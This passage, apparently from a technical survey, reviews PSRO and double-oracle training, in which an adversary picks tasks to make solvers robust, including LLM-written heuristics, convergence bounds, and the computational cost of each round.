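When the adversary can generate tasks, it can look for weaknesses that no fixed list of tasks would reveal. Wang and colleagues tried this on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have trained neural networks to find good routes quickly, but usually on maps where the cities are scattered evenly at random. The networks often do much worse on other maps.

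In the game, the learner's pool holds networks that plan routes and the adversary's pool holds map generators. Each generator produces a new map every time it runs, so it is a task distribution, not a single task. The adversary's payoff is the optimality gap, the excess length of the learner's route as a share of the shortest possible length:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{length of the learner's route}-\text{shortest length}}{\text{shortest length}}$$

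This objective is a form of regret, so the adversary gains no advantage from a map on which every route is long. Every set of cities has a shortest route, so every map can be solved. In parts of the training, Wang and colleagues used only route length, which they considered close enough to the full objective.

Wang and colleagues' generator starts with evenly scattered cities. A small neural network, trained to widen the gap, then decides how far each city may move at random. The learner is an existing type of network that starts with a complete route and improves it through thousands of small changes. They trained it with reinforcement learning for seven rounds of 40 epochs each. The ordinary version, trained only on evenly scattered cities, also got 280 epochs, so longer training of the learner doesn't explain the difference between them.

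On new maps with 100 cities, the average gap was 6.24 per cent for the ordinary network and 2.77 per cent for the one trained with PSRO. With 50 cities the gaps were almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.88 per cent. Wang and colleagues made the test maps by adding random Gaussian shifts to evenly scattered cities. Their generator modifies maps in much the same way, so this is a fairly easy test of generalization, although they describe the test maps as unlike any in training.

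TSPLIB, a public library of travelling salesman problems, is a harder test because neither player influenced it. The neural solver's average gap there fell from 17.12 to 5.13 per cent. This is a large improvement, but Google's OR-Tools, a conventional program, averaged 3.46 per cent on the same problems. Exact solvers can find the shortest routes for maps of this size, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about training than as a way to plan routes.

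Wang and colleagues also average the action probabilities of their best solvers at every step, whereas standard PSRO draws one policy for each episode. Because the weights are fixed, the average doesn't reproduce the mixture, and the equilibrium guarantee doesn't carry over to the combined solver, although it did well in the tests. Running several networks at each step also takes longer, so Wang and colleagues keep only enough solvers to cover 99 per cent of the probability, usually one to three.

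Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *ASP*, extended the approach to maps of different sizes. Their generator can produce a wider variety of maps, and training moves from 20 cities up to 100 as the solver improves. The result is one network for all sizes, which they compared with networks trained separately for each size. They applied the method to two existing solvers, both trained with reinforcement learning:

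| Average gap | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model, ordinary training | 5.95% | 65.77% | 53.30% | 41.67% |
| Attention Model, ASP | 1.81% | 3.98% | 5.60% | 3.79% |
| POMO, ordinary training | 0.01% | 0.42% | 2.81% | 1.09% |
| POMO, ASP | 0.09% | 0.59% | 1.67% | 0.78% |

The Attention Model's very large gain comes mostly from how badly the ordinary version did on unfamiliar maps. The ASP version also used a larger network. POMO, the stronger solver, had much less room to improve. It got better only at 100 cities and slightly worse at 20 and 50.

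ASP also worsened results at small sizes on related problems. In one variant, the salesman collects prizes and pays a penalty for each city he skips. ASP reduced the Attention Model's mean gap on this problem from 16.69 to 11.32 per cent, but raised its gap at 20 cities from 2.88 to 12.05 per cent. ASP also led to longer routes on some larger TSPLIB maps. On one with 264 cities, ordinary POMO found a route of length 51,812, while the ASP version found one of length 55,643. A user who mostly has small problems, or who cares about one particular map, could therefore get worse results with ASP despite its better average.

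### Language models as oracles

A language model can serve as the oracle by writing programs, as in Ke and colleagues' Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO). The learner's pool contains Python programs that solve problems, and the adversary's pool contains Python programs that generate them. The payoff is again the average gap between the learner's result and a reference solution. ASRO trains no neural networks and uses no reinforcement learning.

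The learner's programs fill in one decision rule within a fixed algorithm. Ke and colleagues tested three kinds of problem:

- **Online bin packing:** items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The program scores the bins that have room, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. The aim is to use as few bins as possible.
- **The travelling salesman problem:** a search algorithm improves a route through small changes. The program adjusts the distances that the search works with, so that it stops returning to the same poor route.
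- **Vehicle routing:** vehicles with limited capacity deliver goods from a depot. The program chooses the next customer to visit.

Each oracle runs a small evolutionary search. It keeps a population of 10 or 20 programs and prompts a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write variants by trying a completely different idea, combining the common ideas of several programs, adjusting the constants in one, or simplifying one. The search runs the variants against the opponent's mixture and keeps the best. After two to four cycles, the best program joins the pool. ASRO repeats this process for eight rounds.

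Ke and colleagues draw at least 30 to 40 per cent of the learner's training instances from a fixed generator, to keep the adversary from pulling training too far from ordinary problems. Very small shares sometimes made training unstable because the solvers specialized in the adversary's latest problems, while very large shares left the adversary with too little influence. The limits on the task distribution in GiRL serve a similar purpose to this minimum share.

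The baseline, Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), uses the same language model and the same kind of search but trains only on problems from the fixed generator. ASRO did better on every benchmark reported. These are some of the main results:

| Average gap | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| TSPLIB, up to 200 cities | 0.77% | 0.21% |
| TSPLIB, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Hard bin-packing set, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
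| Hard bin-packing set, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Vehicle routing, set B | 12.22% | 10.49% |
| Vehicle routing, set M | 54.22% | 22.45% |

The bin-packing results show where an adversary can help most. The two rows use the same items and differ only in the order of arrival. If small items come first, a greedy program packs them tightly, and the large items that follow each need a new bin. In this order, EoH did no better than two simple textbook rules. ASRO's adversary wrote generators that put items in misleading orders, including one that sorted them by size and then shuffled them in blocks. In one round, the strongest generator produced sequences that seemed easy to pack at first but later left many small, unusable spaces. The learner's next program balanced a tight fit against the risk of leaving such spaces, which training on randomly ordered items does little to encourage.

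ASRO's absolute results vary widely between problems. Its travelling salesman programs came within one per cent of the optimum on small maps, but its vehicle routes were 10 to 29 per cent longer than the reference solutions. The vehicle-routing program chooses customers one by one and never revises a route, which limits how well any decision rule can perform.

The gaps also contain some measurement error. On a TSPLIB map with 225 cities, the reported gap was −0.9 per cent, which would make the route shorter than the shortest possible one. The route and its reference length must have been measured slightly differently. During training, each estimate of a program's performance relied on only two to five instances from each generator, so ASRO could have selected some programs by luck. However, five repeated runs on the hardest benchmark for each problem also showed improvement.

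COvolve, by Sygkounas and colleagues, also uses a language model, GPT-5.2, for both oracles. When the model writes a new environment, its prompt includes the code of the learner's policies and their probabilities. It can therefore look for mistakes by reading the code, which an adversary can't easily do when the policies are neural networks. The final maze policy was a complete planning algorithm that identified which keys and doors mattered, searched for the most efficient sequence of moves, and planned again after every step.

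Because each new COvolve policy responds only to the latest environment, the results are evidence about keeping and mixing old policies, not about training new ones against a mixture of tasks. Sygkounas and colleagues tested the policies in three standard mazes and in Town02, a town in the CARLA driving simulator that their system had not used in training. These are the average scores out of 1:

| | Latest policy | Equal mix of all policies | Equilibrium mixture |
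|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in Town02 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The latest policy and the equilibrium mixture both solved the mazes every time, so the mazes can't show which is better. Sygkounas and colleagues note that these mazes are much simpler than the ones their system generated. The driving test can show a difference, but there were only two training runs, and the mixture's lead of 0.09 is no larger than the standard deviation of the latest policy's scores. This is weak evidence that the mixture drives better in a new town. The stronger result comes from the generated environments, where the latest policy had forgotten how to handle earlier ones.

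In the COvolve study, Sygkounas and colleagues used reinforcement learning only as a comparison, training standard algorithms directly on individual generated environments. In the first maze, one algorithm succeeded in 12 per cent of episodes and another in 68.5 per cent, but both failed completely in two later mazes. The learners were rewarded only for reaching the goal and did not first train on a gradual sequence of easier mazes. Their failure shows that the later mazes were hard to learn from scratch, but not how PSRO with reinforcement learning would have performed.

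In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of oracle more directly, but in games between agents instead of games against a task-picking adversary. One game was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, which rewards a player that can spot patterns. They ran 20 rounds of PSRO with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the policies, and compared this with PSRO using neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They then played both against 43 human-written programs, many from past competitions.

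The best-balanced version of the language-model method scored an average of 159.8 per match, and its worst result against any of the programs was a loss of 37.7. The trained networks averaged −108.9, and their worst result was a loss of 423.2. A player who always chooses at random would break even on average, so the networks had learned habits that opponents could exploit.

This comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Hennes and colleagues also list a simpler reinforcement learner, using figures from earlier work, whose worst loss was only 8.6, although its average score was close to zero. The language model's training data may also have included programs for rock-paper-scissors. The model might have less of an advantage in controlling a walking robot, where success depends on precise forces that are hard to write as rules. An oracle that writes code is most promising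 when a short program can express a good policy, as in mazes and packing.

### How much of the gain comes from the game?

A learner trained with PSRO usually sees more varied tasks than the baseline, and it may also train for longer and end up with more policies. Any of these differences could improve its results without an equilibrium. Ke and colleagues tested some of these explanations on the travelling salesman problem.

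In one alternative, they trained EoH on a fixed blend of five kinds of map: evenly scattered cities, clusters, rough grids, rings, and maps with a dense patch in one corner. This gives the learner variety without an adversary. In another, the learner and adversary trained against each other but kept only their latest programs. This memoryless self-play has an adversary but no pools and no mixtures. The table also includes a version of ASRO that stopped after 2,200 seconds:

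| Average gap | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 | Evenly scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 0.77% | 1.99% | 3.40% | 4.20% | 0.27% |
| EoH, five kinds of map | 0.44% | 1.17% | 2.03% | 3.66% | 0.28% |
| Memoryless self-play | 0.30% | 1.06% | 2.22% | 3.50% | 0.22% |
| ASRO | 0.23% | 0.67% | 1.73% | 2.82% | 0.06% |
| ASRO, 2,200 seconds | 0.32% | 0.94% | 2.42% | 3.99% | 0.12% |

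The first four columns are TSPLIB maps. ASRO's figures here differ slightly from its main results, where the gap for the smallest maps was 0.21 per cent. The difference gives some idea of how much such numbers vary.

The full version of ASRO did best in every column, so the pools and mixtures seem to add something. But the simpler methods account for much of the improvement. On the TSPLIB maps, training on five fixed kinds of map achieved about 40 to 80 per cent of ASRO's gain over EoH, and self-play achieved about 50 to 90 per cent. ASRO's advantage was clearest on evenly scattered cities, where the simpler methods barely helped.

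Running time explains part of ASRO's remaining advantage over EoH. When Ke and colleagues limited both methods to 2,200 seconds, EoH's gaps were the same as in the main comparison, and ASRO still beat it, but by less. On maps with more than 1,000 cities, the gap was 4.20 per cent for EoH and 3.99 per cent for ASRO. Ke and colleagues explain that EoH soon stops improving on a fixed set of problems, while ASRO can use extra time because its problems keep changing.

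The same time limit isn't reported for the two simpler alternatives, varied fixed data and self-play. On maps with more than 500 cities, both had smaller gaps than ASRO had after 2,200 seconds, but they may have run for longer. It is therefore unclear whether ASRO would beat either with equal time, at least on large maps.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Ke and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReEvo, a search method in which the language model also comments on earlier attempts and uses those comments to write new programs. On the smallest TSPLIB maps, ReEvo alone had a gap of 0.38 per cent, and adding the game lowered it to 0.30 per cent. For maps with more than 1,000 cities, the gap fell from 3.65 to 3.53 per cent. The game helped in every column again, but on TSPLIB it helped ReEvo much less than it had helped EoH because, as with POMO, the stronger baseline left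 less room for improvement.

The choice of language model mattered about as much. On maps with 501 to 1,000 cities, ASRO's gap was 0.96 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash and 3.00 per cent with the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B. ASRO with the small model still beat EoH with DeepSeek on all but the largest maps, so a better training game can partly make up for a weaker model.

The probabilities in the learner's mixture also affect the results. In Town02, an equal mix of COvolve's policies scored 0.13, while the equilibrium mixture from the same pool scored 0.71. Many of the older driving policies were bad, and an equal mix uses them as often as the good ones. Wang and colleagues also found that equilibrium weights gave their route planners smaller gaps than equal weights did, and that the difference grew with the number of cities. Keeping old policies therefore helps only if the learner has a good way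 to decide how often to use each one.

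## Does the training converge, and after how many rounds?

The experiments above ran for a fixed number of rounds, such as seven for the route planner and eight for ASRO. If it had no round limit, PSRO with exact oracles and finitely many policies and tasks would eventually stop at an equilibrium. But this could take far more rounds than is practical, and the standard proof does not cover most robots controlled by neural networks.

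### Why double oracle ends at an equilibrium

Suppose there are $P$ policies and $N$ tasks. In each round, the algorithm finds an equilibrium $(\sigma,q)$ of the restricted game, with value $\hat v$. No policy in the learner's pool earns more than $\hat v$ against $q$, and $\sigma$ earns at least $\hat v$ on every task in the adversary's pool. If the learner's best response to $q$ and the worst task for $\sigma$ are both in the pools already, then

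$$\max_{\pi}U(\pi,q)\ \le\ \hat v\ \le\ \min_{\theta}U(\sigma,\theta).$$

The learner therefore can't earn more than $\hat v$ by changing its policy, and the adversary can't push the return below $\hat v$ by changing the task, so $(\sigma,q)$ is an equilibrium of the full game. If either response is missing from the pools, the algorithm adds it and continues. Starting with one policy and one task, it can add at most $P+N-2$ more policies and tasks in total, so it must stop by round $P+N-1$.

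This limit is rarely useful, because even a small environment allows an astronomical number of policies.

### Games that need almost every strategy

The slow case can happen even in small environments. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. If the numbers are equal, both players score 0. Otherwise, the player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players choose $n-1$.

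Double oracle climbs towards this number one step at a time. If $m$ is the highest number the opponent might play, then $m+1$ wins 2 points against $m$ and at least 1 against anything lower. Any number above $m+1$ always wins only 1 point, so the best response is never more than one above the highest number found so far.

Zhang and Sandholm fit a huge version of this game into a small environment by having each player enter its number as $k$ binary digits, one per step, without seeing the other player's digits. The environment needs only a few states per digit to track who is ahead and whether the difference could still be exactly one. With 20 digits there are 1,048,576 possible numbers, and double oracle needs more than 500,000 rounds if both players start with numbers in the lower half.

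Stopping early doesn't give a good approximation either, because until the pools reach the top number, the next number up beats everything in them by at least 1 point. The example also applies to an adversary that picks tasks. The adversary sees nothing during the episode, so it can choose its number beforehand, and each number is then a task.

In this game every best response and every restricted equilibrium is unique, so the result doesn't depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. In games where both players see the full state, however, Zhang and Sandholm's examples with a small equilibrium rely on unlucky tie-breaking. They also consider a rule that adds a response only if it improves the player's payoff by some minimum amount. With this rule, one of their slow examples no longer works, but the number game is just as slow.

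Changing the meta-solver doesn't remove the problem. For any meta-solver that uses only the payoffs between strategies already in the pools, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Global PSRO, construct a game of any chosen size in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or does so only after adding every strategy. The equilibrium may need just one strategy. A solver with access to the full payoff table could then finish within three rounds, but PSRO is meant to avoid needing that table.

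These are worst cases that researchers built to be slow. Double oracle finished in 47 rounds on the sensor-avoidance problem of McMahan and colleagues. Zhang and Sandholm write that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. But nobody has a simple test to predict whether training will converge quickly on a new set of tasks.

### How many policies the final mixture needs

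With $N$ tasks, some optimal mixture uses at most $N$ policies, however many policies exist. Each policy can be treated as a point with $N$ coordinates, one for its return on each task. Mixtures fill in the space between these points and form a solid shape. The best mixture lies on the surface, because the learner could move from any point inside the shape to a mixture that earns more on every task. Each flat face of the surface has at most $N-1$ dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem any point on it is a blend of at most $N$ of its corners, each of which is a single policy.

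With 20 tasks, the learner therefore needs at most 20 policies at the end of training. In the wind example, which has three tasks, it needs only two.

However, PSRO may train many other policies before it finds the ones it needs. In the wind example, it starts with the upright policy, which the final mixture doesn't use. In the number game, the equilibrium has one policy and one task, but the algorithm may go through hundreds of thousands of others first.

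### Reweighting a fixed list of tasks

There is a different way to train that comes with a usable limit on the number of rounds. The adversary keeps all $N$ tasks available from the start and gives them equal probabilities. In each round $t$, the learner trains a best response $\pi_t$ to the current probabilities $q_t$. The adversary then measures the new policy's return on every task and moves probability towards the tasks where it did badly:

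$$q_{t+1}(\theta)\ \propto\ q_t(\theta)\,e^{-\eta\,U(\pi_t,\theta)}.$$

The number $\eta$ controls how fast the probabilities change. In the wind example, dividing the returns by 10 puts them between 0 and 1. The best response to equal probabilities is to stand upright, which then earns 0.2 in wind from either side and 1 in calm. With $\eta=0.4$, one update lowers the probability of calm weather from 0.33 to 0.27 and raises the probability of each wind to 0.37.

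This update rule is known as multiplicative weights. It is a no-regret algorithm, which means that over many rounds the adversary does almost as well on average as if it had known the best single task in advance. (This regret concerns the adversary's choices over time, not the learner's shortfall on a task.) For returns between 0 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$, the standard bound after $T$ rounds is

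$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi_t,q_t)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi_t,\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

The same square-root term appears for a no-regret adversary in *Online Double Oracle*. Each return on the left is at least the value of the game, $v$, because a best response to any mixture of tasks earns at least that much. The minimum on the right is the worst-case return of a mixture that gives all $T$ policies equal probability. This mixture therefore comes within $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ of the best possible worst-case return. To bring the error down to $e$, it is enough to run

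$$T=\frac{\ln N}{2e^2}$$

rounds. For 20 tasks and an error of 0.1, a tenth of the range of returns, this is about 150.

The argument is standard. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, covers the general case of a no-regret player whose opponent always best-responds. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) applies it to an attacker who looks for noise that fools several image classifiers at once. That paper's bound has a looser constant, which would give about 1,200 rounds instead of 150.

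Each of the 150 rounds is a full training run. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, or about 600. Adding tasks increases the number of rounds much less, since 1,000 tasks need about 345 rounds for an error of 0.1. The experiments in the previous section were far shorter. After eight rounds with 20 tasks, the formula allows an error of 0.43, so the guarantee is almost useless.

PSRO has no comparable limit but can be much faster. In the wind example, it finds the exact equilibrium at the fifth stage, while the formula gives 55 rounds for reweighting to come within one point. In the number game with 20 digits, however, reweighting needs about 700 rounds for an error of 0.1 on the rescaled returns, while double oracle may need over 500,000. The adversary would still have to measure each new policy on more than a million tasks.

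In the reweighting method, if each policy earns up to $\epsilon$ less than the true best response, the final worst-case return falls by at most an additional $\epsilon$. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (2021) proves a related result for sequential decision problems, with $\epsilon$ again added to the error. Solving the linear program on the 150-by-20 payoff matrix gives a mixture of at most 20 policies that is at least as robust as the mixture of all 150.

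### Why a round can make the learner worse

More training doesn't always make PSRO's mixture more robust. In the wind example, adding a policy lowered the true worst-case return from 2 to 0.67. The meta-solver considers only the tasks in the pool when it sets the mixture, so it can shift probability from a safer policy to a new one that does well on those tasks.

McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give an even simpler case with three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and A and C draw. If both players start with A, each can gain 1 by switching to B, so the exploitability is 2. PSRO adds B to both pools, and both players then choose B. Each can now gain 2 by switching to C, so the exploitability rises to 4. In a larger version with nine strategies, it rises in every round except the last. According to *Self-Play PSRO*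 (2022), there is no limit to how much exploitability can increase before PSRO converges.

A user who stops PSRO early can return the mixture with the best worst-case result so far instead of the latest one. This takes no extra training, because the adversary's oracle already searches for a task on which each mixture does badly. However, the result is only as reliable as that search, and some other mixture of the same policies might be better still.

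### Finding the safest mixture in the pool

Anytime PSRO looks for that better mixture directly. It limits the learner to the policies in its pool but lets the adversary use any task:

$$\max_{\sigma\ \text{over the pool}}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ U(\sigma,\theta).$$

This value can't fall when a policy joins the pool, because the learner can still choose any of the old mixtures and the adversary has the same tasks as before. In the game with A, B and C, the method chooses A two thirds of the time and B one third, which lowers the exploitability to $\tfrac43$ instead of raising it to 4. In the wind example, the robot would have kept standing upright at the third stage.

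If all the tasks fit in a short list, the designer can do the learner's half of this repair simply by putting every task in the payoff matrix from the start, as Yang and colleagues did with their 20 tasks. If the payoffs and the meta-solver are exact, adding policies can then never lower the learner's worst-case return on the list.

The adversary's half is harder because the adversary has to find the hardest mixture of its known tasks against every possible policy, including those not yet trained. An exact version would need many best responses per round, and McAleer and colleagues used 100 in one poker experiment. Anytime PSRO trains only one policy at a time. While the policy learns, a no-regret algorithm keeps adjusting the task probabilities against it, and the policy joins the pool at the end of the round. The same procedure runs with the roles reversed to find new opponents for the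 learner's pool.

With exact oracles, this approach greatly reduced exploitability in random games with 500 strategies per player. Results with deep reinforcement learning were more mixed. On Leduc poker, a small card game, Anytime PSRO performed about as well as PSRO but fluctuated less. It did better on Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards. The difference was clearest in a simple game with continuous actions, where PSRO took about five million episodes to get back to the exploitability of a random starting policy. Anytime PSRO's exploitability stayed below PSRO's throughout and rarely rose.

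The guarantee of steady progress doesn't carry over to the deep learning version, since a partly trained opponent can miss the worst case. McAleer and colleagues also warn that the method can get stuck if an oracle keeps returning a strategy already in the pool when an equally good new one exists. Steady progress can still be slow, and they leave open how to reduce the maximum number of rounds.

### Choosing which policy to add

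Anytime PSRO makes good use of the pool it has, but each new policy is still a response to a single mixture. A strong response to one mixture may add little to the pool as a whole. Global PSRO therefore trains several candidates and tests how much each would improve the pool:

1. Choose several mixtures of the strategies in the pool, one from an ordinary meta-solver and the rest at random.
2. Train a response to each mixture. One neural network represents all the responses and takes the mixture as an extra input, which avoids training a separate network for each.
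3. For each response, estimate the lowest exploitability that any mixture could reach if the response joined the pool.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained to test it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with others on 13-card Goofspiel, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same total number of simulation steps, including those spent testing candidates. The table gives the estimated exploitability per player of the best mixture in each pool, averaged over four runs. NeuPL also represents the whole pool with one network, but it doesn't compare candidates in this way. The version of NeuPL shown had the lowest final exploitability of the alternatives tested:

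| Simulation steps | 19.2 million | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with equilibrium mixtures | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL with the AlphaRank meta-solver | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO needed 38.4 million steps to surpass the level that ordinary PSRO reached after 153.6 million. Anytime PSRO clearly outperformed ordinary PSRO early on, but the two performed about equally by the end. The choice of candidates seems to account for much of Global PSRO's gain. In smaller games, performance dropped most when Zhang and colleagues trained only one candidate or picked among the candidates at random.

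Global PSRO's progress still wasn't perfectly steady. Its estimated exploitability rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, although noise in training and measurement could explain this. In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, ordinary PSRO sometimes did slightly better than Global PSRO.

The theory behind Global PSRO assumes exact oracles. With them, the method keeps double oracle's guarantee of finishing in a finite number of rounds, and it can avoid the worst case on the slow games that Zhang and colleagues constructed. If the equilibrium needs only one strategy, the expected number of additions to the pool approaches a limit of at most four as the number of candidates grows. Zhang and colleagues have no useful bound for games in general.

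### A meta-solver found by a language model

Li and colleagues searched for a better meta-solver using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the versions that score well are kept. AlphaEvolve rewrote both the code that chooses mixtures for training and the code that chooses the final mixture. It scored each version by the exploitability at the end of PSRO on four small games.

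The resulting program was complicated, so Li and colleagues removed the parts that didn't help on new games and rebuilt the core as a simpler method, PM-PSRO. It compares each policy's payoff with the average for the pool and keeps a running total of the differences. Each policy with a positive total gets a probability proportional to that total, and the others get none. PM-PSRO repeats this more times as the pool grows, then averages the probabilities from all the steps.

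After 100 rounds, the original program and the simpler version both ranked in the top three on all 18 games tested, with the lowest exploitability on 12. Four of the 18 games had also been used in the search. Li and colleagues used exact best responses and exact payoffs, which limited them to games small enough to search completely. These conditions are favourable for studying meta-solvers but quite unlike training a robot. Li and colleagues report only one run of the search and offer no convergence guarantee. PM-PSRO computes its mixtures from the pool's payoffs alone, so the worst-case theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to it too.

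Faster ways to solve the restricted game have a similar limitation. The main theorems of *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) bound how much an opponent could gain with strategies already in the pools. Exploitability in the full game also includes a "discovery gap" for strategies the algorithm has not yet found.

Researchers tested all these repairs on abstract games or games between two or more players, such as poker. The reasoning behind the repairs also applies to an adversary that picks tasks, but the size of the improvement may differ.

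### Noisy training and random search

The termination proof assumes that the oracles return something already in the pool once no further improvement is possible. Reinforcement learning almost never does this, because two training runs produce networks with different weights even if both robots walk equally well. The pool could therefore grow forever without improving, so PSRO with neural networks has to stop when the estimated gap is small. The bound for approximate oracles then depends on errors that nobody can measure.

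Noisy payoffs make small gains hard to detect. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 2, so a new policy that appears to gain 1 point may be no better than the old ones.

Lanier and colleagues, whose adversary adds three random tasks per round, argue for a weaker form of convergence, in which PSRO approaches an equilibrium as long as both pools keep receiving new strategies. This makes sense in the long run, because random tasks eventually land close to every possible task, but it gives no number of rounds.

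The number of rounds needed depends heavily on how many parameters define a task. If dangerous tasks make up 1 per cent of the range and each round samples three tasks at random, it takes about 100 rounds to have a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one dangerous task. With ten parameters, a dangerous region that covers half the range of each parameter fills only about a thousandth of the space, and reaching the same 95 per cent chance would take about 1,000 rounds.

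### Tasks with continuous parameters

Friction, mass and wind speed can take any value in a range, so the adversary has infinitely many tasks and the counting proof no longer works. For games with a continuous payoff and compact strategy sets, Adam and colleagues prove that double oracle with exact oracles reaches an approximate equilibrium, for any tolerance above zero, after finitely many rounds. Each player's mixture then contains finitely many strategies.

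With a tolerance of zero, the algorithm may run forever. The mixtures may not even converge, because several best responses can be equally good and the algorithm may keep switching between them. The theorem guarantees only that some subsequence of the mixtures converges, and that every convergent subsequence has an equilibrium as its limit. Adam and colleagues also note that the measured gap can rise between rounds, although it eventually goes to zero.

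The tolerance must be positive because some continuous games have only equilibria that spread probability over uncountably many strategies, which no finite pool can represent exactly. According to *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021), limits on the number of strategies in an equilibrium are known only for particular classes of continuous games. The rule of at most $N$ policies for $N$ tasks therefore has no general counterpart here.

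In simple cases, a few strategies can still be enough. Adam and colleagues tested a game in which each player picks a number between −1 and 1. At equilibrium, one player always picks 0.2 and the other randomizes between just two numbers, −1 and 1. Double oracle approached the value of this game much faster than fictitious play. In this test, the computer could find best responses by checking evenly spaced numbers, which is far easier than training a robot to walk. The theorem does not bound the number of rounds needed to reach a chosen tolerance.

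The designer could instead replace the continuous range with a grid and use multiplicative weights. Ten parameters with ten values each give $10^{10}$ tasks, and the formula gives about 1,150 rounds to reach an error of 0.1. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, but the adversary would have to measure every policy on all $10^{10}$ tasks. The guarantee would also cover only tasks on the grid, unless returns change slowly between grid points.

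### Proofs for discrete actions, experiments with continuous ones

Work on robust robots often pairs a convergence proof with experiments the proof doesn't cover. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used PSRO to train robots against an adversary that disturbs their observations or actions at every step. They prove that their method, GRAD, reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length and the set of actions is finite.

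The proof assumes that each trained response falls short of the best one by at most $\epsilon/4$. GRAD stops when the measured exploitability is below $\epsilon/2$. The two shortfalls add at most another $\epsilon/2$, so the true exploitability is then below $\epsilon$. In any round where GRAD doesn't stop, at least one player has found a new deterministic policy. There are finitely many of these, so GRAD must eventually stop.

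This last step fails in the experiments, which used five simulated MuJoCo robots with continuous actions. If a motor can apply any force in a range, there are infinitely many deterministic policies, so the pools may never run out of new ones. Continuous observations cause the same problem even with discrete actions, because a policy can change its action at any of infinitely many thresholds. There is also no way to check that each trained network was within $\epsilon/4$ of the best response.

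The experiments give separate evidence of robustness. Liang and colleagues froze the robots' trained policies and trained new adversaries against them from scratch. When these adversaries disturbed the robots' observations in ways that changed only gradually, policies trained with GRAD earned an average return 45 per cent higher than those trained with the strongest alternative. A policy can do well on this test without being near an equilibrium, and the result doesn't show how much further training would have helped.

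The robot experiments of Lanier and colleagues have the same gap between theory and practice, because the forces on the joints and the adversary's two parameters are continuous. The theorem of Adam and colleagues allows continuous parameters but requires exact best responses, whereas FARR trains its policies for a fixed number of steps and draws its tasks at random.

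## How much computation does it take?

With neural networks, PSRO trains at least one new policy in every round, usually for millions of simulated steps, and this training accounts for most of the computation. Solving the restricted game takes about a second, and measuring the payoffs takes little computation until the pools become very large. The total rises steeply, however, if the adversary also needs the best possible return on each new task.

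### The cost of one round

The simplest unit of cost is the simulation step, in which a policy chooses one action and the simulator works out what happens next. Suppose the learner adds one policy per round and the adversary adds $k$ tasks. If the pools hold $m$ policies and $n$ tasks when the round begins, the number of steps in the round is

$$T+S+k\,T_e+E\,H\left[n+k(m+1)\right].$$

Training the learner's new policy takes $T$ steps, and searching for new tasks takes $S$. For each new task, training an evaluator, an extra policy used to estimate the best achievable return on that task, takes $T_e$ steps. The last term is the number of steps needed to fill in the payoff matrix, where each new entry takes $E$ episodes of $H$ steps. The new entries come from running the new policy on the $n$ old tasks and all $m+1$ policies on the $k$ new ones.

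The FARR experiments provide real numbers for this formula. For the HalfCheetah robot, Lanier and colleagues trained every policy for 7 million steps. They added one learner policy and three tasks per round, and trained an evaluator for each task in the same way as the learner's policy. They picked the tasks at random, so the search cost almost nothing. Each matrix entry took 100 episodes of up to 200 steps, or at most 20,000 steps. If training runs for 20 rounds, and we ignore the initial pools, the costs are:

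| Simulation steps | 20th round | All 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's policies | 7 million | 140 million |
| Evaluators | 21 million | 420 million |
| Search for tasks | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Payoff matrix | at most 2.3 million | at most 24 million |

Training takes 28 million steps per round and 560 million over 20 rounds, as much as training 80 separate policies for 7 million steps each. Domain randomization trains only one policy, but Lanier and colleagues trained it until it stopped improving, which may have taken more than 7 million steps.

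The final matrix has 20 rows and 60 columns, and filling its 1,200 entries takes about 4 per cent of all steps. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of rounds, but filling the matrix would take as many steps as the training only after about 470 rounds.

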